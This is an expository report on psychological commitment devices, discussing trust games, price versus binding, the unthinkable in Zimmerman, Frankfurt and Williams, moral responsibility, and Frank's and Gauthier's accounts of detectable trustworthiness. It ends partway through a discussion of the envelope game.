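# Making a broken commitment unthinkable: psychological commitment devices, their benefits and their costs

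## What does it mean to make breaking a commitment unthinkable?

A psychological commitment device is something in a person's own mind, such as a feeling, a value or a habit of thought, that makes the person more likely to keep a commitment. Guilt is a familiar example, because someone who would feel wretched after breaking a promise has an extra reason to keep it. Some people never weigh the guilt against the gain, because they do not consider breaking the promise at all.

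Game theorists and economists study such barriers because a person others can rely on often does better than one who chooses afresh at every moment. Philosophers study them through questions about the will, and psychologists through experiments on promises, temptation and the things people refuse to sell. But a barrier strong enough to stop a person from breaking a promise for gain may also prevent a justified breach, meaning one that is right all things considered. Whether the protection is worth that drawback depends first on what exactly the barrier does, which a small game shows best.

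### A price and a binding

Suppose that A can trust B with something, say money for a joint venture, and that B will then either keep his word or break it. The payoffs are these:

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A does not trust B | 0 | 0 |
| A trusts B, and B keeps his word | 10 | 10 |
| A trusts B, and B breaks his word | −20 | 30 |

If B cares only about payoffs, he will take 30 rather than 10 once A has trusted him. A can foresee this and would lose 20 by trusting B, so A keeps the money at home. Both then get 0, although both could have had 10. A promise from B does not help, because it does not change the payoffs.

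B loses 10 because he is free to cheat. He would give up anything worth less than 10 to be rid of that freedom before A decides. This is a commitment problem, a situation in which an agent would gain by being bound to a future act that it will later have reason not to do. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) finds the same feature in a class of market failures, which people can escape only by binding themselves to acts that will look unattractive later. The usual word for what A fears is "defection", which covers both breaking a commitment and failing to cooperate with someone who has relied on one's cooperation.

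Now suppose B has a conscience, and the guilt of breaking his word would lower the value of defection by 25. Defection is then worth 30 − 25 = 5 to him, less than the 10 he gets for honesty, so he keeps his word. If A knows this about him, A trusts him. B never feels the guilt, because the prospect of it is enough to deter him. But if the temptation rises from 30 to 60 and nothing else changes, defection is worth 60 − 25 = 35, and B defects despite the guilt. He keeps his word when the temptation is below 35 (10 + 25) and breaks it when the temptation is higher. Stronger guilt would raise that threshold, but no finite amount would remove it.

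Guilt of this kind is a price, meaning a penalty for defecting that a large enough gain can outweigh. A binding is a constraint that rules out defection whatever the gain. If B is bound, the last row of the table disappears, A only has to compare 0 with 10, and the size of the temptation no longer matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality who argues for bindings, used this contrast in the title of a 2008 essay. In the summary that MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?*, reposted on the forum LessWrong, the question is whether ethical rules merely attach a high price to certain acts or hold in every situation, whatever the consequences.

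How much the difference is worth to A depends on how often large temptations come along. A does not need certainty. If p is the chance that B keeps his word, A expects 10p − 20(1 − p), which is positive as long as p is above two thirds. Suppose the temptation is usually 30 but is 60 one time in ten. The B with a conscience then keeps his word nine times in ten, and A does well to trust him. If it is 60 every other time, B is honest only half the time and A stays out. A bound B would win A's trust in both cases. So where the stakes are small and steady, a decent price does nearly everything a binding does, and the argument for bindings has to rest on the rare large temptation. (All of this assumes that A can tell what sort of person B is, which in life is the hard part.)

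Both kinds of commitment device are common outside the mind. In *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, Michael illustrates the game-theoretic view with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who pulls off his steering wheel and holds it out of the window has bound himself. He can no longer swerve, so the last decision is the other driver's. A contract only sets a price, because a signatory can still break it and pay the penalty.

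Contracts also have their limits, as Michael shows with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper would release his hostage if he could be sure that the hostage would not testify. The hostage is willing to sign a promise, but only the courts could enforce it, and the kidnapper is trying to avoid them. Instead, the hostage can confess to some other crime and give the kidnapper the evidence. The kidnapper can then believe the promise, because he could expose the hostage for testifying. But this is only a deterrent, and a hostage who wanted justice badly enough might still testify.

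Putting a large price on breaking a commitment can still fail most of the time. In *Compensating Commitments*, Abramowicz and Ayers (2010) imagine a dieter who wants to lose thirty pounds in a year and has a 10% chance of succeeding without help. With $10,000 at stake, the chance rises to 40%. The figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a device can quadruple someone's chance of success and still leave failure more likely.

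### Ulysses and the later self

B's difficulty was that A had to move first. The dieter has nobody to convince, but he will later want to break his own diet. Economists call this time inconsistency. A person will predictably want to abandon the plan he now thinks is best, even if he learns nothing new in between.

*Commitment*, Collins's course notes on behavioural economics, gives the example of a man who can afford to see only one of three films. An OK film, worth 6 to him, is showing today, a good one, worth 10, comes next week, and a great one, worth 16, the week after. He counts any pleasure that is not immediate at half its value, so today the films are worth 6, 5 and 8 to him, and he would like to wait for the great one. But next week the good film will be worth its full 10 and the great one still only 8, so he will see the good film. If he foresees this, he knows he won't wait for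 the great film, and that his real choice today is between 6 and 5. He therefore sees the OK film tonight, though it is the least enjoyable of the three.

Collins lists two ways a device can help such a man. It can raise the value of the best course relative to the others, or it can force him to stay on it. These are again price and binding. Any penalty above 2 on seeing the good film would change next week's choice, and so would making the film impossible to see.

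The standard example of a commitment device comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear it and live. He has his men plug their own ears with wax and tie him to the mast. Abramowicz and Ayers point out that these are two different devices, since the wax keeps the crew from being tempted, while the rope leaves Ulysses fully tempted but unable to act on it. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, note that he also told the crew to ignore his orders until the ship was out of earshot. Without that instruction the rope would have been little use, because he could have ordered his men to untie him.

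Ulysses used precommitment, which means acting now to restrict or penalise one's own later choices. The Common Reader's *Enticing Our Better Angels* credits the economist Robert Strotz with introducing the term "precommitment device" in 1956. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines the traditional account, in which a person makes a decision calmly to prevent a heated one later. Elster also separates strategic from non-strategic precommitment, and the trust game shows why the distinction is needed. B would bind himself to influence A, whereas Ulysses bound himself to guard against a change in himself. B prefers 30 to 10 and 10 to 0 throughout, and the only thing that changes is that A has already handed over the money.

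A weak barrier can be enough. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, gives the example of the Christmas savings account, whose barriers he calls "ceremonial". Customers deposit money every week until a date in November, sometimes for less interest than an ordinary account earns. They accept the worse terms because the account protects their savings from themselves.

### Where the barrier sits

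Ropes, contracts and savings accounts are all external to the person they bind. Fessler and Quintelier, an anthropologist and a philosopher, use three imaginary suicide bombers to distinguish such external commitments from internal ones. The first expects the attack to secure things he wants, including his family's welfare. The second is outraged at how his people have been treated, feels that his honour is stained and longs for revenge. The third has already recorded a video announcing his plan, and if he backed out, its release would make him and his family outcasts.

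In everyday speech, we would call all three committed. Fessler and Quintelier disagree about the first man, because he is only using a means to an end and would drop it if a better one turned up. The second has a subjective commitment: he values the act for itself, and any penalty for abandoning it would come from within, mostly as painful emotion. The third has an objective commitment. By making the video, he changed his situation so that he will now face an external penalty for stopping, however he feels about the cause. To count as committed in this way, a person must make the change himself. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint also faces an external penalty if he refuses, but Fessler and Quintelier consider him coerced rather than committed.

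In the broader sense used here, a commitment is objective when penalties or barriers outside the agent hold it in place, and subjective when the agent's own emotions, values or habits of thought do. Reputation counts as external, as Fessler and Quintelier argue against the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, who classes concern for reputation, along with emotion, as subjective. Their reason seems sound. Someone who keeps a promise only for praise is like someone who keeps it only for pay, because he may care a great deal about the reward but has no attachment to the promise itself.

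This distinction cuts across the one between price and binding:

| | Price | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | A retirement account with penalties for early withdrawal | The rope that holds Ulysses to the mast |
| **Subjective** | Guilt that costs B 25 | B cannot take breaking his word seriously as an option |

Most of the economics of commitment concerns the upper row, and guilt has its own large literature. The bottom right-hand cell is unusual because nothing physically prevents B from defecting and nobody will fine him, yet defection is missing from his choices, just as if someone had removed it.

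### Conceivable but not an option

In *Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman (1995) describes Connie, who sees a young child on a busy street, screaming for help and bleeding from a gash in the head. To her horror, the other pedestrians walk past. Connie runs to the child, and doing anything else would have been unthinkable to her.

Zimmerman proposes that an act is unthinkable to people when they cannot treat it as a serious option, and so never weigh it against the other things they might do. They may still be able to imagine it. She could picture somebody ignoring the child, since people were doing it in front of her. The reason an act is unthinkable need not be moral. Zimmerman reports that torturing his cat is unthinkable to him, and suspects that this has more to do with fondness for the animal and disgust than with principle.

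He also distinguishes finding an act unthinkable from the act's being unthinkable. Many of Hitler's actions were unthinkable, although Hitler presumably did not find them so. On the reading Zimmerman prefers, calling such acts unthinkable means that it is morally appropriate for a person to be unable to countenance them. That is a moral judgement, whereas saying that someone finds an act unthinkable only describes their psychology. The psychological sense is the one that matters for commitment devices, and "unthinkable" has that sense from here on. A gangster may find it unthinkable to break a promise to his boss, whether or not the promise deserved keeping and whether or not he would be a better man if he could seriously consider breaking it.

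Connie's state could be modelled in the trust game as a very large or even infinite penalty for defecting, and to A an infinite penalty and a binding would look the same. For B they differ considerably. If he faces a penalty, he has to weigh his options whenever he is tempted, even if honesty always wins, but if he finds defection unthinkable, he has nothing to weigh. This also separates him from Fessler and Quintelier's most steadfast subjective type, whose commitment holds because his ranking of the options never changes. That person still ranks defection, though he ranks it last, while Connie doesn't rank walking on at all.

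People can easily call an act unthinkable when they have never had a tempting offer to do it. On ordinary days, someone who would do it for a large enough offer behaves the same as someone whose commitment rules it out. Zimmerman takes no position on whether Connie, who was unable to consider walking on, was also unable to do it.

### Can an emotion be a device?

Writers on commitment disagree about whether a state of mind counts as a commitment device. Frank holds that it does. According to the summary of his theory in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), guilt restrains a person when cool calculation favours cheating, and anger drives him to punish a cheat when calculation favours letting it go. On this view, B's guilt and the hostage's confession are both commitment devices.

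Elster's definition of precommitment requires an action, and Fessler and Quintelier follow him. They define a commitment device as any action that a person takes with the intention of making a commitment more likely to succeed. Opening the retirement account qualifies. They also imagine an alcoholic, demoted for drinking at work, who tapes a copy of the demotion letter to his liquor cabinet so that he will feel the shame again when he needs it. Taping up the letter is a device because it is an action, even though the commitment it supports is subjective. They don't count the shame itself as a device because they prefer to treat the man as one person. Calling it a device, they argue, splits him into a strategist and a creature with feelings, with the first using the second as an instrument.

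A lecture on self-control from MIT OpenCourseWare makes a related distinction. Students who opt into quizzes that can only lower their marks are using a commitment device. The same quizzes are not strictly a commitment device if the lecturer imposes them, although they work in exactly the same way.

The objection has some force against Frank, because nobody chooses to have a conscience. It has less force when people work on their own feelings, or when their parents did it for them. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, in *We Can Do This the Easy Way or the Hard Way*, argue that people train themselves, or are trained by parents and schools, to feel guilt and fear as soon as they give in to temptation. The training is an action and the guilt and fear it produces are feelings, and the disagreement is largely about which to call the commitment device. The same question arises with Ulysses, where "device"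 could mean the rope or the act of tying.

Writers disagree about the vocabulary. Abramowicz and Ayers, for example, avoid "precommitment" as redundant because every commitment concerns the future. This report follows Frank in its use of "commitment device" and Elster in treating precommitment as an action. A commitment device is anything that makes an agent more likely to carry out a commitment when the time comes, so the mental barrier is a device, like the rope that bound Ulysses. Precommitment is the act of installing or protecting the barrier, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied up and told the crew not to listen to him. A woman whose upbringing left her unable to consider breaking her word has a commitment device, but she has never precommitted. She would be precommitting if she later turned down a job because she feared that it would teach her to consider breaking her word.

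## How can someone be unable to do what nothing physically prevents?

When Connie ran to the bleeding child, nothing physically prevented her from walking past him, as other people on the street were doing. If she was still unable to walk past, she must have been unable to choose to. The best-known accounts of this kind of inability come from the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Bernard Williams. Frankfurt locates it in the will, and Williams in a person's character, as it shows when the person thinks about what to do.

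### What the will cannot do

Frankfurt calls this kind of inability volitional necessity. A person under a volitional necessity cannot bring herself to will an act, and so cannot do it. She also endorses this inability and would not want to lose it. Frankfurt discussed such acts in his essay "Rationality and the Unthinkable" and returned to them in the lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously, Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2004).

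One of Frankfurt's cases comes from David Hume, who claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that the preference breaks no rule of logic, but he thinks a man who had it would be literally crazy, because he is prepared to make a choice that the rest of us could not bring ourselves to make. We could not even treat the choice as an open question. Someone who calmly weighed the scratch against the world would have something wrong with him even if he chose to save the world.

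In another case, Frankfurt imagines that he suddenly has a desire to kill his beloved son. Some philosophers think that any desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it, so they would have to say that he has a weak reason to kill his son, outweighed by much stronger ones. Frankfurt finds this preposterous. He has the desire but rejects it, and a rejected desire has no place in his order of preferences, not even last. Connie's attitude to walking on was like this.

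The inability matters more for commitments when the person has some reason to do the act, which few people have for destroying the world. Frankfurt allows that a man may judge an act appropriate, or even think he ought to do it, and then find that he cannot go through with it. Elsewhere Frankfurt describes a mother who decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When she has to hand the child over, she can't, although she still thinks it would be best. Similarly, B in the trust game might conclude that breaking his word was sensible and still be unable to do it.

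Frankfurt traces these necessities to love. To love something, in his sense, is to care about it for its own sake, in a way that allows no substitute and that one cannot start or stop by choice. Someone who loves a thing also cannot help treating its good as a reason to act. People can love a tradition or a moral ideal as well as a person, so a woman could presumably love being true to her word in this way.

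An agoraphobe may also be unable to step out of his front door, though nothing physically prevents him. An addict may be unable to refuse a drug. Frankfurt distinguishes these conditions from the necessities of love because the people who have them submit unwillingly to a force they experience as external. A lover's necessities may be just as irresistible, but they don't coerce him, because he wholeheartedly endorses them. Frankfurt admits that he is simplifying when he stipulates that his lovers are never ambivalent, while real people often love a thing with one part of themselves and not with another. A man who cannot break a promise and half wishes he could falls somewhere between the addict and the lover.

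On the day itself, A has no reason to care which kind of inability B has, since B will keep his word either way. Over a longer period the difference could matter a good deal. An agoraphobe who hates his condition has a motive to seek treatment, while a wholehearted lover has no motive to end his love, and Frankfurt thinks he could not even bring himself to take steps that would make it fade. So B is less likely to remove a barrier he endorses. If he resented it, he would need something like Ulysses's crew to stop him from removing it.

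### The "cannot" that concludes deliberation

In *Moral incapacity*, Williams (1993) asks what we mean when we say, usually in praise, that someone was not capable of acting in a certain way. He calls this a moral incapacity, using "moral" broadly to include personal loyalties and projects as well as duties. Being incapable of something can also be a failing, such as a kind of feebleness.

Bernard Williams distinguishes moral incapacities from psychological ones by their place in deliberation, as Roman Altshuler explains in a chapter of *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (Perry and Herrera, 2013). Most people have a psychological incapacity to eat the brains of a living monkey. They treat it as a fixed fact and plan around it, just as someone who knows he cannot get to work in five minutes leaves the house earlier. A person arrives at a moral incapacity by deliberating. In Altshuler's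 example, a constable asks a butler whether his master is at home. The butler is disposed to be honest, and when he considers his answer, he finds that he cannot say no. He concludes that he must tell the constable the truth, which Williams calls a practical necessity.

The butler has discovered something about himself, because plenty of honest people could have told the lie. In *Moral Incapacity*, Taylor (1995) compares this with the philosopher Peter Winch's argument about Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. Captain Vere finds it possible, and even necessary, to hang a sailor who is innocent before God. Winch would have found it impossible, but he held that he and Vere could both be right, because each finds out something about himself and not a rule for everybody.

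A person with a psychological incapacity might try to do the act and would fail, whereas a person with a moral incapacity will not try. A moral incapacity covers only intentional acts, so a man who could not defraud his friend might still do so by accident, by signing the wrong letter. He cannot drop the incapacity at will, because if he could, it would not be an incapacity.

According to Altshuler, Williams thinks that a moral incapacity holds against incentives but may give way under torture. To answer the possible objection that such a person merely needed a stronger incentive, Altshuler cites the philosopher Gary Watson, who points out that agoraphobes can leave the house when it is on fire. Watson concludes that an incapacity can fail in extreme conditions and still be real in normal ones. This seems right, because every increase in the offer brings a man who can be bought closer to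 defecting, but it may make no difference to a man who would give way only under something as extreme as fire or torture.

In "Persons, Character and Morality", Williams also describes a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some moral theories would have him reason that she is his wife and that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams called the second part "one thought too many". The wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough. Similarly, if B remembers that he gave A his word and then checks whether keeping it is worthwhile, A may wish that remembering the promise had been enough.

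The butler deliberates about what he can say to the constable without asking whether honesty is worth having. The phrase is therefore consistent with the idea of an incapacity that people reach by deliberating, though the two may seem to clash.

### Acts ruled out before any deliberation

This account fits Martin Luther better than it fits Connie. When Luther was called on to renounce his writings before the Emperor Charles V, he is supposed to have answered that he could do no other, and it is easy to imagine the thinking behind his answer. Connie ran without deliberating about whether to walk on. Walking on could have occurred to her, though, so hers is not the case Williams sets aside early, in which someone can't report being unable to do a thing because he has never thought of it.

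Taylor supports the point with the case of a revolutionary who, after deliberating, decides to kill someone who has betrayed his group, and then finds that he cannot pull the trigger. All his deliberation favoured shooting, so his inability to shoot can hardly be its conclusion.

On Williams's account, the deliberation need only be possible, because the incapacity comes from dispositions that the person already had and that deliberating would only have expressed. This fits Connie. Had she stopped to think, she would have concluded that she could not leave the child, so her incapacity is moral even though she did not deliberate. The revolutionary is harder to explain, because he did deliberate and concluded in favor of shooting. A defender of Williams has to say that the revolutionary left something out, perhaps a horror of killing that belongs to his character. That will be true of some revolutionaries.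 But a defender could say it after any failure to shoot, and the account would then no longer distinguish an incapacity that comes from a man's character from one that comes from a trembling hand.

Van Den Beld (1997), in *Moral Incapacities*, is more willing to exclude such cases. He presumes that most people could not have sex with a corpse, and he regards this as sheer psychological impotence, unrelated to deliberation. He is also sceptical about Luther. Altshuler reports that Van Den Beld takes Luther's added "God help me" to mean that people need help in abiding by their necessities. On this reading, Luther had a principle that he actively endorsed. If so, his case is closer to resolve than to a binding, because a man who prays for the strength to stand firm can imagine giving way.

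*Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) defends Williams by arguing that even the supposed counterexamples involve some possible deliberation. It concedes that his account needs additions to deal with the morally unthinkable, and refinement to allow for people who begin to attempt what they cannot do. The revolutionary seems to be one of these people, since he has presumably already raised his gun. The paper also considers moral incapacities that conflict. Suppose that a man who finds it unthinkable to break a promise has innocently made two that clash, so he must break one. The paper proposes that each incapacity holds other things being equal, and argues that this leaves the necessity intact. But A would want to know what the other things are, because B's word now has exceptions that A can't identify.

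Extending the account to possible deliberation seems reasonable if there is independent evidence of the dispositions it relies on, such as how the person has acted before. Without that evidence, an observer cannot tell a moral incapacity from a psychological one. Even the person may find that one has turned into the other. Altshuler imagines a man who runs an orphanage and cannot refuse his beloved anything, including the orphans' money. A year later he sees her as unduly demanding and struggles to stop giving in to her. He may be no better at refusing her than before, but his inability has become merely psychological because he no longer identifies with it.

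### One promise, considered in three ways

An incapacity is a fact about a person's psychology. Philosophers have also asked how one reason could exclude another without outweighing it, and two of their answers help describe how someone like B thinks.

In his book *Practical Reason and Norms*, the philosopher of law Joseph Raz introduced exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Ann comes home exhausted and hears about an investment that she must accept or refuse that night. She refuses, although she doesn't think it is a bad investment. She knows that her judgement is poor when she is tired, and this is a reason not to act on her opinion of the investment. For Raz, a promise is both a reason to do what one promised and a reason not to act on some of the considerations against doing it.

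In "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?", John McDowell argues that when a virtuous person sees clearly what a situation requires, considerations that would otherwise have been reasons to do something else are "silenced", meaning they stop being reasons at all. By contrast, a person with mere self-control feels the pull of the alternative and resists it.

Suppose that B faces the larger temptation from the trust game, where he gets 60 for breaking his word and 10 for keeping it, and that any guilt lowers his payoff by 25, as before.

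| | What the 60 means to B | How he decides | If breaking his word would save a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weighing** | A reason to defect | He compares 60 − 25 = 35 with 10, and defects | He adds the life to the case for defecting |
| **Exclusion** | A reason to defect that he has undertaken not to act on | He can see that he would gain 50, but leaves the gain out of his decision | He asks whether his promise excluded reasons of this kind |
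| **Silencing** | No reason at all | He sees that he gave his word, and keeps it | He asks what the situation requires, and it may no longer be keeping his word |

The reasons a promise excludes depend on its scope. A business promise plausibly excludes B's own profit as a reason to break it, but not saving a stranger's life. This makes exclusion flexible but also unreliable. On Raz's account, the promise gives B an exclusionary reason not to act on the 60, but he may think about it as much as he likes, and if he is tempted, he may well persuade himself that his promise never covered a sum like that. He can also simply ignore the exclusionary reason, because having a reason to do something doesn't guarantee that he will do it.

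Silencing leaves much less room for that kind of argument, much as Frankfurt's rejected desire gives him no reason to shoot his son. But McDowell is describing a virtuous person, who sees the situation correctly and notices if a life is at stake and matters more than the promise. A gangster who finds it unthinkable to break his word to his boss may also feel no reason to do anything else, but McDowell would not credit him with seeing anything correctly.

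### Does Connie deserve credit?

If Connie could not have ignored the child, she may not deserve credit for helping. Zimmerman thinks she probably doesn't, but he avoids the obvious argument that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Frankfurt had attacked that principle with a well-known example. A man called Black wants Jones to do something, and will make him do it if Jones shows signs of deciding otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he seems fully responsible for it.

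Zimmerman accepts the example. He thinks Jones is responsible because Jones acted independently of Black, who would have forced him but never had to. Connie's case is different because the compassion that left her no alternative also made her act. If it was irresistible, it forced her to help, and people who are forced to act do not act freely or earn credit for it.

As Zimmerman reads them, Frankfurt, Susan Wolf and Eleonore Stump would all give Connie the credit. For Frankfurt, she acted as she willed and willed as she wanted to, unlike a typical agoraphobe. Greenspan takes Frankfurt to require only free action for responsibility, while Zimmerman knows of no passage in which he holds someone responsible who has not also willed freely. Connie meets both requirements. Wolf describes a swimmer for whom it is unthinkable not to save a drowning child. He cannot choose otherwise, but Wolf thinks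 he doesn't need to be able to, provided that he can act on choices formed "in the presence of Reason". Stump discusses the biblical Ruth, who will not abandon her mother-in-law Naomi. On Stump's account, Ruth cannot see desertion as in any way a good to pursue, so she cannot will it, but she still stays freely.

Zimmerman replies to all three that welcoming a force does not make it weaker. An agoraphobe who came to love his house would be no more able to leave it. The best defence he can find for them is that Connie would have helped even if she had been able to resist her compassion. Her compassion would then explain why she helped, but the fact that she could not resist it would not, just as Black's presence does not explain what Jones does. Zimmerman is willing to accept this if it is coherent, but he suspects that if a desire explains an act, its strength must be part of the explanation.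 He also notes the awkward consequence that Connie could not decide to help if she believed she had no alternative, just as a prisoner who knows that the door is locked cannot decide to stay in his cell.

More recent work supports Zimmerman's focus on force. Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, discusses a driver, Krishani, who hits a pedestrian because somebody has put a reaction-slowing drug in her coffee. She cannot avoid him in the first version of the case, but in the second she can, though the drug has made that ability slightly less reliable, and she still hits him. Storrs-Fox argues that she is excused in both versions because she was impelled to act as she did, rather than because the accident was unavoidable. The other causes in his examples are a seizure, a fall and broken legs, none of which has anything to do with what the person values.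 Compassion is surely among the things Connie values, so it is a poor candidate for something that impelled her. On this point Frankfurt's side seems to have the stronger argument.

All of this assumes that Connie was unable to walk on, and Zimmerman is not convinced that she was. When a loan officer says he can't approve a loan, he means he can't do so without breaking the bank's rules. Zimmerman suspects that Luther and Ruth meant something similar, and that they were able to do what they called impossible but were "quite unwilling" to do it. He is also not persuaded by Stump's explanation, because he cannot at present see drinking a six-pack of beer as a good thing to do, all things considered, but he could certainly drink one. This doubt matters less for a commitment device than it may seem to. If no offer would ever make Luther willing to recant, then B, with the same attitude to his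 promise, would be as reliable as someone literally unable to break it.

Even a strong conviction that breaking a promise is indefensible does not reliably stop a person from breaking it. Saint Augustine confessed that he had stolen pears even though he thought the theft wholly indefensible, and that this was why he stole them. A person's moral judgements are therefore poor evidence of what is unthinkable to them.

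Part of the disagreement about credit is about wording. Zimmerman accepts that Connie is admirable for having her impulse and acting on it, but denies that she is "laudable", which he thinks requires acting freely. He cites a joke attributed to Mark Twain, that he was morally superior to George Washington because Washington couldn't tell a lie, whereas Twain could and didn't. Even if Connie had acted freely, she might not be laudable in Zimmerman's sense, since he also requires that a person helped because she believed ignoring the child would be wrong, and Connie may simply have felt sympathy for him.

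Zimmerman allows one exception in a note. If Connie had freely and deliberately made ignoring such pleas unthinkable for herself, she might be indirectly responsible for what she does. That would give credit to people who precommit, but not to the woman whose upbringing left her unable to consider breaking her word. Frankfurt disagrees about the woman. He rejects Aristotle's view that we are responsible for our characters because we help to cause them, and argues that people become responsible for a disposition by identifying with it, however they came to have it. On his view, the woman can take full credit for keeping her promises as long as she is glad to be someone who could not do otherwise.

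## Why might others trust someone who would not even consider defecting?

People have a practical reason to want partners like Connie, whether or not she deserves credit for helping the child. In the trust game, A keeps the money at home because B would take the 30. If B could not bring himself to take it, and A knew this, both would get 10. But A cannot read B's mind, and a cheat has reason to pretend to be honest. A mental barrier therefore gives others a reason to trust someone only if they can detect it in some way, and writers on the subject disagree about how well they can.

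### Feelings that other people can see

Robert Frank, who counts guilt and anger as commitment devices, argues that people have feelings that can harm them because those feelings also bring benefits, but only when others can detect them. Guilt makes a man give up whatever he could have gained by cheating. Anger may get him hurt in a fight over a small sum, and love may keep him with a sick wife when he could leave. But people who can see that he is prone to guilt will do business with him, people who can see his temper will think twice before cheating him, and a woman who can see that he loves her will risk marrying him.

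Feelings such as guilt also correct for impatience, as Collins explains in his summary of Frank's theory. The gain from cheating is immediate, while the damage to reputation comes later, so an impatient person gives the damage little weight. Guilt comes early enough to weigh against the gain. Patient calculation would have the same effect, but Frank points out that evolution works on existing traits and need not produce the best solution.

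Frank's theory requires such feelings to be hard to fake, since otherwise cheats would display them too and people would stop trusting the displays. Collins doubts that they are hard enough to fake, because many psychopaths seem trustworthy. If faking is easy, though, it is odd that people trust displays of emotion so much. Perhaps cheats can fake well enough at first, but other people soon find them out. In that case, an honest person's advantage would come from their record, and their visible guilt would matter less than Frank supposes.

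Frank's argument does not require perfect detection, and he expects honest people and cheats to coexist. For example, suppose that in the trust game A can pay 2 to find out for certain whether a particular B is honest, and that a share h of all Bs are. Trusting without checking earns A 10h − 20(1 − h), or 30h − 20. Checking, and then trusting only the honest, earns 10h − 2, which is more whenever h is below 0.9. So while fewer than nine in ten are honest, A checks, and the honest get 10 while the cheats get nothing. Once more than nine in ten are honest, A trusts without checking, and the cheats get 30 while the honest get 10. If whichever type does better becomes more common, the population settles at about one cheat in ten.

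It can also go wrong. With fewer than two honest people in ten, checking costs A more than it brings in, so nobody trusts anybody and honesty has no advantage. (Frank is more hopeful about this case, because he expects the few honest people to take great trouble to find one another.)

### How good does detection have to be?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier calculated when a disposition to cooperate benefits people if others can detect it only imperfectly. What he calls straightforward maximisers do whatever benefits them most at the time. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, even if cheating would benefit them more, and defect against the rest.

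Suppose that these people meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate (if they don't, both defect). Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and ends up with 0. Starting from the 1 that both get when they defect, a constrained maximiser gains another 1 with probability rp and loses 1 with probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximiser gains another 2 with probability rq. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

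- constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward: 1 + 2rq

The first is larger when p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, p has to be more than three times q. If only one in ten is, p has to be more than eleven times q, so the disposition is hardest to sustain where it is rare. A larger payoff for defecting also raises the required ratio. If a lone defector gets 21 instead of 3, p has to be more than 21 times q even when half the population are constrained maximisers.

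Unlike Connie, Gauthier's cooperators size up each partner and defect against those they distrust. Someone who found it unthinkable to defect against anybody would do worse, because known cheats could exploit him every time. A barrier that applies only to breaking one's word has an advantage, because a person can be as suspicious as he likes when choosing whom to give his word to and still be unable to consider cheating once he has given it.

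Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, object to the game theory behind this account. They read Frank as committed to Gauthier's constrained maximisation, and they endorse Ken Binmore's criticism that no consistent mathematics can be given for games that allow it. The trust game suggests why. Payoffs in game theory are meant to include everything a player cares about. Once B's guilt is included, defection is worth 5 to him and honesty 10, so he no longer turns down a higher payoff by being honest. If he is bound, he does not have the option of defecting. B does not choose the worse option in either case, and anyone who thinks he does has modelled the wrong game.

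This point about description seems right, and it counts against Gauthier's further claim that acts from a rational disposition are themselves rational. It is a weaker objection to the calculation, which only compares how two types of people fare, as a biologist could compare two types of bird.

Ross and Dumouchel still think Frank is partly right. On their account, emotions are social signals whose meaning depends on cultural conventions, rather than inner states. These signals help people settle which game they are playing. Emotions can then commit people in an assurance game, where each player wants to cooperate if the other does, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two neighbours might each be willing to spend Saturday mending a shared wall, but only if the other turns up. A show of enthusiasm is enough to reassure them both, and neither gains by faking it. Ross and Dumouchel's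 revision of Frank's theory offers little help in B's case, because he would gain 20 by faking honesty.

### Cooperating without looking

People sometimes lose trust in a person just because he asks what a favour will involve. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with a model called the envelope game, and gives the example of a colleague who is asked to proofread a paper and first wants to know how many pages it has.

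In each round, B receives an envelope that contains the size of the temptation to defect. The temptation is usually small but occasionally large. B can open the envelope or leave it shut, and then he cooperates or defects. A sees whether B looked and what he did, and decides whether to end the relationship. If A stays, another round follows with a fixed probability.

Suppose B gets 1 in each round he cooperates, and each round has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another. If he defects, he gets 2 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2. A gets 1 when B cooperates and loses 10 when B defects. If B always cooperates, the relationship lasts ten rounds on average, so it is worth 10 to each of them.

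If A tolerates looking and leaves only after a defection, B will open every envelope. When he finds 2, he cooperates, because taking it would end a relationship worth more. When he finds 20, he takes it, since 20 now is better than the 10 he could expect from cooperating for as long as the relationship lasts, or the 16.4 or so from cooperating now and defecting at the next large temptation. B benefits from this arrangement, but A gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 in an average round, so A should leave.

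If A leaves as soon as B looks in the envelope, B then has no future with A to protect and may as well take whatever is inside. That is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 on average, compared with 10 for keeping the envelope shut and cooperating.

| What B does | When A leaves | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, and defects when he finds 20 | After a defection | 17.1 | −4.3 |
| Looks, and takes whatever he finds | As soon as B looks | 5.6 | −10 |
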